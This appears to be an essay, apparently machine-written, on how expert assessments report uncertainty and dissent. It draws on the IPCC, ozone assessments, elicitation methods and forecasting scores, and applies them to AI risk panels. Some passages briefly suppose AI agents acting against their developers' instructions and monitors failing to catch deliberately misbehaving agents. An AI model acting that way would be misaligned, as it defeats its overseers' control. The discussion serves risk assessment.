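If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In 2001 the IPCC judged that the sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could lose ice after that. New observations then showed parts of the sheet changing much faster than computer models had simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many stopped trusting the models.

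According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors of the 2007 assessment had at least four options:

- use the models anyway, with warnings about their limits
- publish several rough estimates side by side and discuss how far to trust each
- calculate the parts they understood and call the result a probable lower bound
- calculate those parts and assume that ice would keep flowing into the sea at its recent rate.

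They chose the last option, which gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, and noted that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the summary, they added that faster flow could raise the sea further, but that there was no consensus on how much. They also wrote there that the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the flow increased in line with temperature, but they left this out of the table. Many readers remembered the numbers but overlooked the warning.

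For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved and examined IPCC documents. They concluded that new evidence only partly explained the omission, and that how the IPCC chose and organised its writing teams also mattered. In a passage reprinted in Curry (2012), *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, they report that interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This counts against the simplest explanation, that colleagues silenced a worried minority.

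No IPCC rule forced the omission either. Its working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and said how confident it was. The authors who covered climate sensitivity also showed widely differing estimates.

Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that fully exploring uncertainty had become more useful to governments than consensus, which may exclude or downplay extreme possibilities. A letter to the journal *Science*, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused them of several misleading statements and objected to their suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Several of the IPCC report's authors have defended their choice as the best judgment possible at the time.

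They reasonably refused to invent a number, but they should not have published an incomplete range that looked complete, because someone designing a sea wall mainly needs the top of the range. Calling the figures a probable lower bound would have prevented much of the confusion and required no new science.

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 ice sheet experts for their own estimates. In a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, the experts' combined median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. After an adjustment for temperature, the top of their likely range was 94 centimetres, compared with 35 in the IPCC's 2013 report. The experts were less certain than those in a similar exercise six years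 earlier. Bamber and colleagues note that this is not unusual, because research can show that a problem is more complicated than people had thought.

| Assessment | Figure for 2100 | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m in total | Left out of the range, with a warning in the text |
| IPCC, 2013 | 0.06–0.35 m from ice sheets, high emissions | Likely range only; the text allowed for several tenths of a metre more |
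| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 0.22–1.12 m from ice sheets, 5 °C of warming | Included in each expert's estimates |
| IPCC, 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m in total, very high emissions | A separate low-likelihood case reaching 1.61 m |

The figures have different starting dates and assumptions, so the last column is the more useful comparison. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* cites the 1.61 metre figure, which is the 83rd percentile of projections that include processes the IPCC has little confidence in. Publishing that case separately lets planners see it without mistaking it for the expected outcome.

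Reporting the severe case separately from the main range also makes it easier to challenge. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), a Dartmouth College announcement, reports modelling that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. If that is right, the IPCC can revise its severe case without changing its main range.

### Whether scientists lean towards the less dramatic answer

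Brysse and colleagues think the ice sheet case belongs to a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Outside critics push them in the same direction.

Sea level provides some of the best evidence that scientific assessments can understate severe outcomes. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than models had simulated. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. This bias may occur even without political pressure. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the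 dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, though no industry had a stake in the answer.

The IPCC has also overstated climate change and its effects. Its first assessment, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and the sea rose by less than its median forecast. The 2007 volume on impacts included the badly exaggerated claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC withdrew in 2010.

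Brysse and colleagues also describe NASA's warning in February 1992 that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Its scientists had found very high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman promised no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell". The episode is better evidence of what scientists risk when they warn early than of exaggeration in assessments. It is weak evidence of exaggeration because the warning came in a press release and the chemistry behind it was sound.

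The least-drama thesis is plausible for climate science, but Brysse and colleagues probably state it more generally than their evidence supports. Temperature projections after 1990 were about right, so much of the case rests on sea level and ice, where models lacked important processes. Some of the reviews they cite used overlapping data. Oppenheimer co-authored the 2007 critique, the interview study, the least-drama paper, the 2019 elicitation and *Discerning Experts*, so these works support each other less than works by five separate teams would.

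An AI panel should respond to this bias by recording what members think before they negotiate the text, which is safer than raising all its estimates. Some AI researchers may hesitate to sound alarmist, but researchers can also attract attention by predicting disaster, and companies can attract investors by making their systems sound powerful. Nobody has shown whether the pressure to understate or the pressure to exaggerate is stronger.

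### What consensus is good for

Requiring consensus filters out weak claims. The IPCC's mistaken 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers would not have survived if it had needed the agreement of several glaciologists. An assessment that printed every member's preferred theory would leave governments to judge the science they had asked the panel to judge for them.

Agreement is especially valuable after a public argument, because a government could use the shared findings without choosing a side. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, scientists disagreed fiercely about whether global warming was strengthening hurricanes. Ten experts with a wide range of views later agreed in a joint assessment that warming would probably shift storms towards greater intensity, but that nobody could yet tell whether past changes exceeded natural variation.

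Publishing dissent also means that a company that wants to delay regulation needs only one sympathetic panel member to make a well-supported finding look controversial. The panel should therefore ask dissenters for an alternative estimate and the evidence behind it, and publish any dissent that provides both, even if only one member holds it. It should also report how many members agree with each dissent.

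### Experiments on group estimates

Psychologists have tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. A short formula helps to explain the results:

Squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from the group's average. If the right answer is 10 and two people say 4 and 16, each is wrong by 6, but their average is exactly right. After talking, they might say 14 and 16. The average squared error of their individual estimates has then fallen from 36 to 26, but the squared error of their average has risen from 0 to 25.

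In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

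When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much less diverse, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider relying on that range was more likely to miss it. The students nevertheless became more confident. An official who sees close agreement among experts could also become more confident without good reason.

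Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reached a more positive conclusion. They gave 16 questions to students at the University of Pennsylvania, with more than 90 people in each of three conditions. In two conditions, groups of 8 to 10 discussed each question online for 90 seconds and could explain their reasons. After the discussions, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any.

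The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Gürçay and colleagues counted improvements in individuals' estimates, while Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's average. The formula implies that the Zurich students must also have improved individually, because diversity fell while the group's error hardly changed. But exchanging reasons probably helps more than exchanging numbers, since people can learn new information from a reason.

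Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Social influence tended to improve a group's average when a few first guesses were extremely high, and to make it worse when the guesses were spread more evenly. In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess for murders was 838 when the true number was 198, because a few people guessed far too high. Pulling those guesses towards the rest would make the average more accurate.

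Estimates of AI risk, like students' guesses at crime statistics, often include many low answers and a few high ones. This pattern alone is no reason for a panel to move the high estimates closer to the rest, because they may come from the only members who have noticed a real danger. The students' guesses are a poor guide to whether high estimates of AI risk are mistaken. The panel should collect private estimates before any discussion, collect them again afterwards, and publish both sets.

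### What a single figure hides

If eight experts put the probability of a disaster at 1% and two put it at 30%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.8%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 2.1%. Nobody on the panel believes the probability is 6.8% or 2.1%. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the risk exceeds 5%, it looks wasteful by the median and worthwhile by the mean, so the decision to buy it would depend on the choice of average.

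None of these figures shows the split. Ten experts who all said 6.8% would produce the same mean, but they would be telling governments something different. More research might move all ten estimates a little, whereas in the divided group it might show that one side is wrong.

Before publishing a disagreement, the panel should check that everyone answered the same question. In the ice sheet study, one expert used different definitions of the physical processes and another misread the baseline, so the organisers left out the affected answers. A panel that only averaged the numbers might have reported both misunderstandings as scientific disagreement.

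### Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting

Structured elicitation collects judgments by a set procedure, so that the most senior or talkative member has less influence. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately and give their reasons. A moderator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can then revise their answers over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied in two. But in its classic form, the rounds continue until the experts agree, which brings back the pressure to agree. A panel should fix the number of rounds in advance and report whatever disagreement remains.

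The IDEA protocol (*investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate*), which the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues helped to develop, allows more conversation. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses the differences with a facilitator, who makes sure people examine the evidence for the extremes. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree at the end.

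Both procedures normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician and co-author of the 2019 ice sheet study, developed a method that gives more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well:

1. Experts give three values for each quantity: a low one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle one, and a high one that has a 5% chance of being too low. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces a question of this kind, which asks how many millimetres Greenland's ice will add to sea level by 2100.
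2. They do the same for "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the organisers can check. Bamber and colleagues used 16.
3. The organisers score each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the stated probabilities were right.
4. They also score how informative the expert is. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. They multiply the two scores to get a weight, and give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off.

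Each expert's low and high values should enclose the truth 90% of the time, or on about 14 of the 16 seed questions. An expert who enclosed it 14 times, with hits and misses split evenly above and below the middle values, would score about 0.99 for accuracy. One who enclosed it only eight times would score about 0.001. Bamber and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, so the second expert would have had no influence on the result. Only eight of their 22 experts counted towards it. The cut-off with the best combined score would have left just two, but they chose a looser one to keep a broader range of people.

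Performance weighting usually produces narrower ranges than equal weighting. In the ice sheet study, equal weighting gave ranges roughly twice as wide as the best-scoring weights did, but the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a stricter test on 33 earlier studies, setting weights with 80% of the seed questions and checking them on the rest. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 studies because it was more informative, although its statistical accuracy was lower than that of equal weighting.

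A bridge inspector may gladly accept that trade, but it is less attractive for a catastrophic risk, where too narrow a range may leave out the outcome that matters most. Experts also argue about how to combine answers. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) did so with critics of their earlier ice sheet study in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. An AI panel should publish the equally weighted result, the performance-weighted result and the individual answers, because governments need to know if the two results lead to different decisions.

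### Why AI seed questions are hard to write

Seed questions should resemble the real ones, but experts have no track record of judging disasters that have never happened. A panel could ask how many software tasks the next leading model will complete and check the answers within months. Someone who predicts that well may still know little about whether a terrorist group could use the model to make a weapon. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on.

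Breaking a disaster into steps makes its risk easier to estimate. For a biological attack, the steps might include getting instructions, obtaining materials and completing the laboratory work. Researchers can test some steps, so the panel could ask experts to predict the results of a study of novices before publication. Researchers cannot safely test others, such as whether anyone would attempt the attack. The panel should say which parts of its estimate rest on tested judgment.

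The workshop participants also discussed using either superforecasters or language models that simulate experts. Superforecasters are useful for questions about adoption or company behaviour, but less obviously useful for technical questions. Simulated experts are cheap, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. But a panel assessing AI would then rely on the kind of system it was meant to assess, and it should not count simulated answers as members' votes.

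### Publishing severe outcomes that are unlikely

A panel that reports only a likely range can leave out most of the danger. Bamber and colleagues asked experts how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2200 with 5 °C of warming. The experts' likely range ended at 2.5 metres, but they saw a 5% chance of a rise above 7.5 metres, three times as high.

The chance of a severe outcome also depends on whether several things go wrong together. Three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time will all fail together once in 8,000 attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 20 if the same trick defeats all of them. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked their experts how likely one ice sheet was to lose an extreme amount of ice if another did, and allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that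 their parameters are independent. Many also cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so their totals may be lower bounds.

An AI assessment should give severe outcomes their own short section, as the IPCC did in 2021. For each outcome, the panel should describe how it could happen, give the range of members' probabilities and say which possible causes the panel left out. If members can't agree on any probability, the panel should still describe the outcome and explain why they disagree.

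### How the AI bodies report dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. According to the disclaimer in its first report, the members' agreement with the report is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". But the disclaimer doesn't identify which findings anyone rejected, so readers can't tell whether an objection concerned a minor detail about computer chips or the whole discussion of losing control of AI.

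The January 2025 International AI Safety Report said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. That is much more useful than a general disclaimer, but readers could not tell how many experts held each view or what evidence might change their minds.

A better paragraph might read like this, with invented numbers:

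> We asked ten members how likely it is that, before the end of 2030, an AI agent acting against its developer's instructions will cause at least $10 billion in damage. Eight said about 1%, because they expect companies to notice and stop such an agent early. Two said about 30%, because they expect companies to run far more agents than their staff can supervise. Discussion did not change these answers. All ten agree that current tests cannot rule out such an event. They have read the same studies and disagree mainly about how well monitoring will work on a large scale. A trial in which monitors try to catch deliberately misbehaving agents would help settle this disagreement. If the monitors missed more than one agent in ten, six of the eight who said about 1% would raise their estimates above 5%. We have not averaged the answers, because an average would describe neither group.

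This takes about 150 words, so a panel could do it for its five or ten most important disagreements. The sentence about what would change members' minds is the hardest to write and probably the most valuable, because governments can use it to decide which research to fund.

A panel can publish its members' estimates without names, as the US Federal Reserve does when it shows its policymakers' interest-rate forecasts as unlabelled dots. Anonymity makes it easier for a company researcher to give a high estimate, or for a well-known campaigner to give a low one, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the dissenters share an employer. The panel could keep the numbers anonymous, report any conflicts of interest within each group, and let members sign a one-page dissent.

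## Writing findings that can be checked, and checking them

Once a panel has published its members' estimates, a later panel can check whose were closest, if the question had a definite answer. Many statements in AI assessments are too vague to check this way. In February 2026, for example, Bengio and colleagues wrote about AI progress to 2030 that "current trends are consistent with continued improvement". Improvement could mean anything from slightly more accurate spelling to the automation of most software engineering, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove the statement wrong.

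### Rewriting a vague sentence

A checkable finding needs a defined quantity, a date, a probability and the conditions under which the probability applies. With invented numbers, the sentence about AI progress might become:

> There is a 75% chance that, by 31 December 2028, at least one AI system on public sale will complete half or more of a fixed set of 50 software jobs without human help, for less than $1,000 per job. Each job took a skilled programmer 30 to 50 hours. An independent evaluator will keep the jobs secret and run the test in January 2029. We assume that worldwide spending on AI data centres stays at or above its 2026 level in 2027 and 2028. If it falls below that level, we put the chance at 50%.

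Secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers. The cost limit determines in advance whether a system that needs thousands of attempts counts. If the panel thinks there is a 90% chance that spending will hold up, and gives the outcome a 75% chance if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't, its overall probability is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50%, or 72.5%.

Officials care more about jobs and security than about 50 programming tasks, so the panel should keep its general sentence and add a few checkable ones. It should also give probabilities for tasks of several lengths. Otherwise, a system that completes 24 of the 50 tasks would make a nearly correct forecast look wrong.

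Leaving the quantity undefined causes confusion even in a mature field. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported that industrial emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes to about 2073, then gave 2040 as the expected date outside the polar regions. A reader could infer a 33-year delay, but the reported delay was seven years. The 2073 date is probably when chlorine and bromine return to their 1980 level, which assessors had projected for 2066, and 2040 is probably when ozone itself recovers.

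### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses calibrated language, fixed words tied to stated probabilities or levels of confidence. Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the current system in a 2010 guidance note for lead authors. These are its main terms for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
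| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence describes how well founded a finding is. To choose a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then pick one of five levels from very low to very high.

Someone could be very confident that an ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% might still be the best estimate, but with low confidence, because ten tosses could change it a lot. An official who receives a low-confidence estimate of an AI risk has a stronger reason to pay for more research before making a decision that is hard to reverse. But low confidence doesn't mean the risk is small, and a panel should say so wherever it uses the term.

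The IPCC normally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high or very high confidence. An AI panel that copied this rule would give no probabilities for many of the worst risks. It would do better to give probabilities and label them as low confidence.

Confidence levels are also hard to check. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC defined high confidence as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so a reviewer could check whether about 80 of every 100 such findings held up. The 2010 guidance removed the numbers. Reviewers can still test whether high-confidence findings hold up more often than medium-confidence ones, but they no longer have a stated rate to compare either group with.

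### What readers make of the words

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have repeatedly tested whether people understand these terms. In a 2009 study, they gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers tended to choose values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their views on climate change also affected their answers.

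A larger study in 2014 had more than 10,000 participants across 24 countries and 17 languages. Only about a quarter of their interpretations fell within the IPCC's ranges when they saw the words with a separate table of definitions. Printing the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", raised the share to about 40%.

That gain is worth a few extra characters, but most answers were still outside the range. The direction of the error matters for safety. If a panel calls a safeguard "very likely" to work and a reader takes it to mean 70%, the reader will expect failure at least three times as often as the panel does. If the panel calls a disaster "very unlikely" and the reader takes it to mean 30%, the reader will be far too worried. A panel should print a number in every important sentence and use the word only as a reminder.

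### Scoring probabilities

A forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen. The usual way to judge such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. Here is an example with three invented forecasts:

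| Forecast for the coming year | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public AI system passes a chosen coding test | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| A developer withdraws a released model | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| An AI agent causes $1 billion in damage | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

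Calibrated words make scoring less exact, which is another reason to publish numerical estimates. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the finding's score could be anything from 0.44 to 1, depending on where the estimate lay in the range that "likely" covers.

A panel also needs many forecasts before its score means much. If it gives ten findings a 90% probability each and only seven come true, it looks overconfident. But if the findings are independent, a calibrated panel would see seven or fewer come true about 7% of the time. Easy questions can make any panel look good, so reviewers should compare the panel's score with that of a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", on the same questions.

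### Scoring the inputs separately

Many projections are conditional. Climate scientists estimate how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path, and economists or governments decide which paths to consider. Comparing only the projected temperature with the observed one tests both judgments at once, so an error could come from either.

Forcing is the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance. In a simplified model, warming equals forcing times the temperature response per unit of forcing. Suppose scientists projected a forcing of 2 units and a response of 0.5 °C per unit, giving 1 °C of warming. If the forcing turned out to be 1.5 units and the warming 0.75 °C, their projection was too high, but their estimate of the response was right. If the forcing was 2.5 units and the response 0.4 °C per unit, the warming would match the projection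 only by luck, since both inputs were wrong, and the match would not be a good reason to trust the method.

Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues made this separation in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They compared 17 projections, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations. When the team compared warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 were consistent.

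The best-known miss was James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which overestimated warming by about 50%. His model's response to forcing was about right, but he had assumed too much growth in CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol later phased out, and in methane.

This is a good record, especially for the oldest models, which were built when there was little observed warming to fit them to. But several projections covered short periods in which natural variation left wide margins of error, and many of the models shared the same physics. The 17 results are therefore weaker evidence than 17 independent tests would be.

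An AI panel could separate its inputs in the same way. A forecast of how many serious incidents AI agents will cause depends on how many agents companies deploy and how often each one goes wrong. Economists may be best at estimating deployment, and safety researchers at estimating how often agents go wrong. A single score for the total would not show which group needed to improve.

### The date of Antarctic ozone recovery

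Every recent edition of the ozone assessment includes a projected date for the Antarctic ozone layer's return to its 1980 level. Nobody can check these dates against the outcome yet, but readers can compare editions to see how the projection has changed.

| Edition | Projected Antarctic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Around the middle of the century |
| 2006 | Between about 2060 and 2075 |
| 2010 | Much later than in other regions |
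| 2014 | Somewhat after the middle of the century |
| 2018 | In the 2060s |
| 2022 | Around 2066, with a range from 2049 to 2077 |

The large change came in 2006, mainly because scientists found a better way to represent how ozone-depleting gases behave in the polar regions. The later projections are compatible, but the wording in 2010 and 2014 was so vague that the date could have slipped by a decade unnoticed. In November 2026, after the science panel submitted its latest executive summary, NOAA (2026) reported that recovery was still on track for "later this century". That wording is fine for a press release but too vague for a later assessor to check closely.

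The 2022 date also has a condition attached. As WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts it, the date holds if current policies remain in place. Researchers have since tested how much the date depends on particular gases:

- For *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, scientists simulated the illegal production of CFC-11. If factories had put the gas into foam and stopped over ten years, slow leaks would delay recovery by about two years. If people had used it in a way that released it immediately, such as in a solvent, the effect might be small.
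- *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* concerns a solvent that the treaty doesn't control. Earlier modelling had found a delay of 17 to 30 years if its concentration kept growing rapidly. If emissions stay near their 2019 level, the delay is about five years, compared with a world without them.

Without a record of these emissions, an assessor who found the ozone hole still open in 2070 could not tell whether the atmospheric models had failed or people had released more gas than expected.

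Some inputs can already be checked, including the assumptions that only 0.5% of feedstocks would escape and that feedstock use would decline. Reimann and colleagues found that about 3.6% escaped and that use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's summary of their study. Regularly scoring those two assumptions could have exposed the problem decades before the recovery date.

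Assessors should also avoid judging a long-term trend by a single year. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. According to WMO, the amount of ozone-depleting gas in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The gas measurement is a much better test of whether the treaty is working.

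### How forecasters did on AI

The best scored record for AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. As the institute explains in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

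Both groups badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
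| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts had 0.84, both close to the worst possible. The experts were less wrong because they gave the result almost four times the probability. The four questions all depended on the pace of progress in language models, so they count as fewer than four independent failures.

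Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2024 such machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. An AI panel that raised all its estimates to correct for past underestimates would risk overestimating some developments.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it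 still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

This strongly supports printing a simple trend projection next to every numerical judgment a panel makes. If members expect something different from the trend, they should explain why, and the next edition should report whether their judgment or the projection was closer.

### Looking back at the January 2025 report

The first full Safety Report is old enough to check. It mostly describes the state of the evidence at the time, so treating every sentence as a forecast would be unfair. But officials used the report after it came out, and they needed to know how long its statements would stay true.

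| Statement in January 2025 | Record by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI could not yet carry out long projects alone, such as several days of programming | Agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Reasonable when written, but going out of date |
| Experts broadly agreed that current AI lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control | The UN panel found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in the July 2026 breach | Not a forecast, but unsafe to rely on by mid-2026 |
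| If trends continued, some models by the end of 2026 would use about 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest | Developers rarely publish the figures | Well specified, but hard to check |

The compute projection is the best written of the three because it gives a quantity, a date and a condition. But it gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether its writers thought the trend was likely to continue. The statement about loss of control most needed an expiry date, because it concerned the AI of early 2025 and an official could have quoted it 18 months later as if it still applied.

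The report's warnings fared better. The 2025 report described growing use of AI by hackers, and Bengio and colleagues reported more evidence of this a year later. The direction was right, but the 2025 report did not say how much evidence would count as growth. Similarly, Bengio recorded in the May 2024 interim report that some experts thought a slowdown was "by far most likely". The slowdown did not come in the following two years, but because their view had no date attached, those experts can still argue that it is coming.

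On this record, the Safety Report was cautious and made few clear errors. But it also made few claims that risked being wrong, and its range for future progress was so wide that no outcome could have proved it wrong, so it is hard to tell how good its writers' judgment was.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If a panel's warning persuades governments to prevent a disaster, a reviewer who checks only whether the disaster happened will mark the warning as a mistake. Hansen's 1988 projection was too high partly because governments limited CFCs. Similarly, Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 ozone hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases were still at their peak.

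That estimate is credible because scientists understand the chemistry and can measure the gases. An AI panel could easily excuse a failed forecast by saying that things would have been worse without its warning. To guard against this, the panel can name in advance the action that would reduce the risk and estimate the probability of harm with and without it. If nobody takes that action and the harm doesn't occur, the result counts against the warning, though not conclusively.

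Comparing organisations that acted on a warning with those that didn't can help reviewers judge whether it was useful. Suppose a panel warns that AI-assisted attackers will exploit a flaw in the software that power companies use. If attackers then break into 3 of the 100 companies that fixed the flaw and 12 of the 100 that didn't, the warning was probably useful, even if there was no national blackout. The companies that fixed the flaw may have been better run in other ways, so reviewers should also compare how often attackers had broken into each group before the warning.

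### Disasters too rare to score

Repeated scoring works poorly for catastrophes. If one expert puts the annual probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is 90% by the first estimate and 99% by the second, so such a decade barely helps to decide between them. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and evidence from an actual catastrophe would come too late.

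In the institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so short-term records gave little reason to trust the long-term views of either the worried or the unworried over the other group's. This evidence is weak because it rests on only 38 questions. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

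A more promising approach is to score precursors, events that would have to happen before the disaster. Suppose a panel thinks an attack requires an AI system with a particular skill (50% likely), a safeguard that fails (20%) and an attacker who tries (10%). If these are the chances of each step given the earlier ones, the risk is 1%. If a system then acquires the skill and tests show that the safeguard fails 60% of the time, the risk becomes 1 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. The panel can correct its estimate without waiting for an attack. But the 10% estimate remains untested, and the disaster might come by a route that the panel never listed.

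Near misses provide similar evidence. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied incidents at power plants by asking how likely each one was to lead to reactor core damage, given the safeguards that still worked. An AI panel could do the same. If a year had 40 minor incidents with a 0.1% chance each of becoming a catastrophe, and two serious ones with a 5% chance each, the combined chance would be about 13%, assuming independence. A panel that had put that year's risk at 1% would need to explain the difference.

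Engineers know how a reactor's pumps and valves work, but AI assessors would have to guess many of these chances. Two experts could reasonably give the July 2026 breach very different values, so the panel should have several people independently estimate each incident and publish the spread.

Counts of near misses also depend on how hard people look for them. If companies monitor their agents more closely, reported incidents may rise while the danger falls. The panel should track incidents per million hours of monitored use, along with the share of use that anyone monitors. Regulators should avoid punishing a company merely for reporting a near miss.

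## Keeping the body alive, in use and under review

Nobody can score a panel's forecasts for 2030 unless the panel, or a successor that kept its records, still exists in 2030. Many review bodies don't last that long. The US government ended 150 advisory committees at its science agencies in 2025, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists count reported in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House said the committees it dissolved were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

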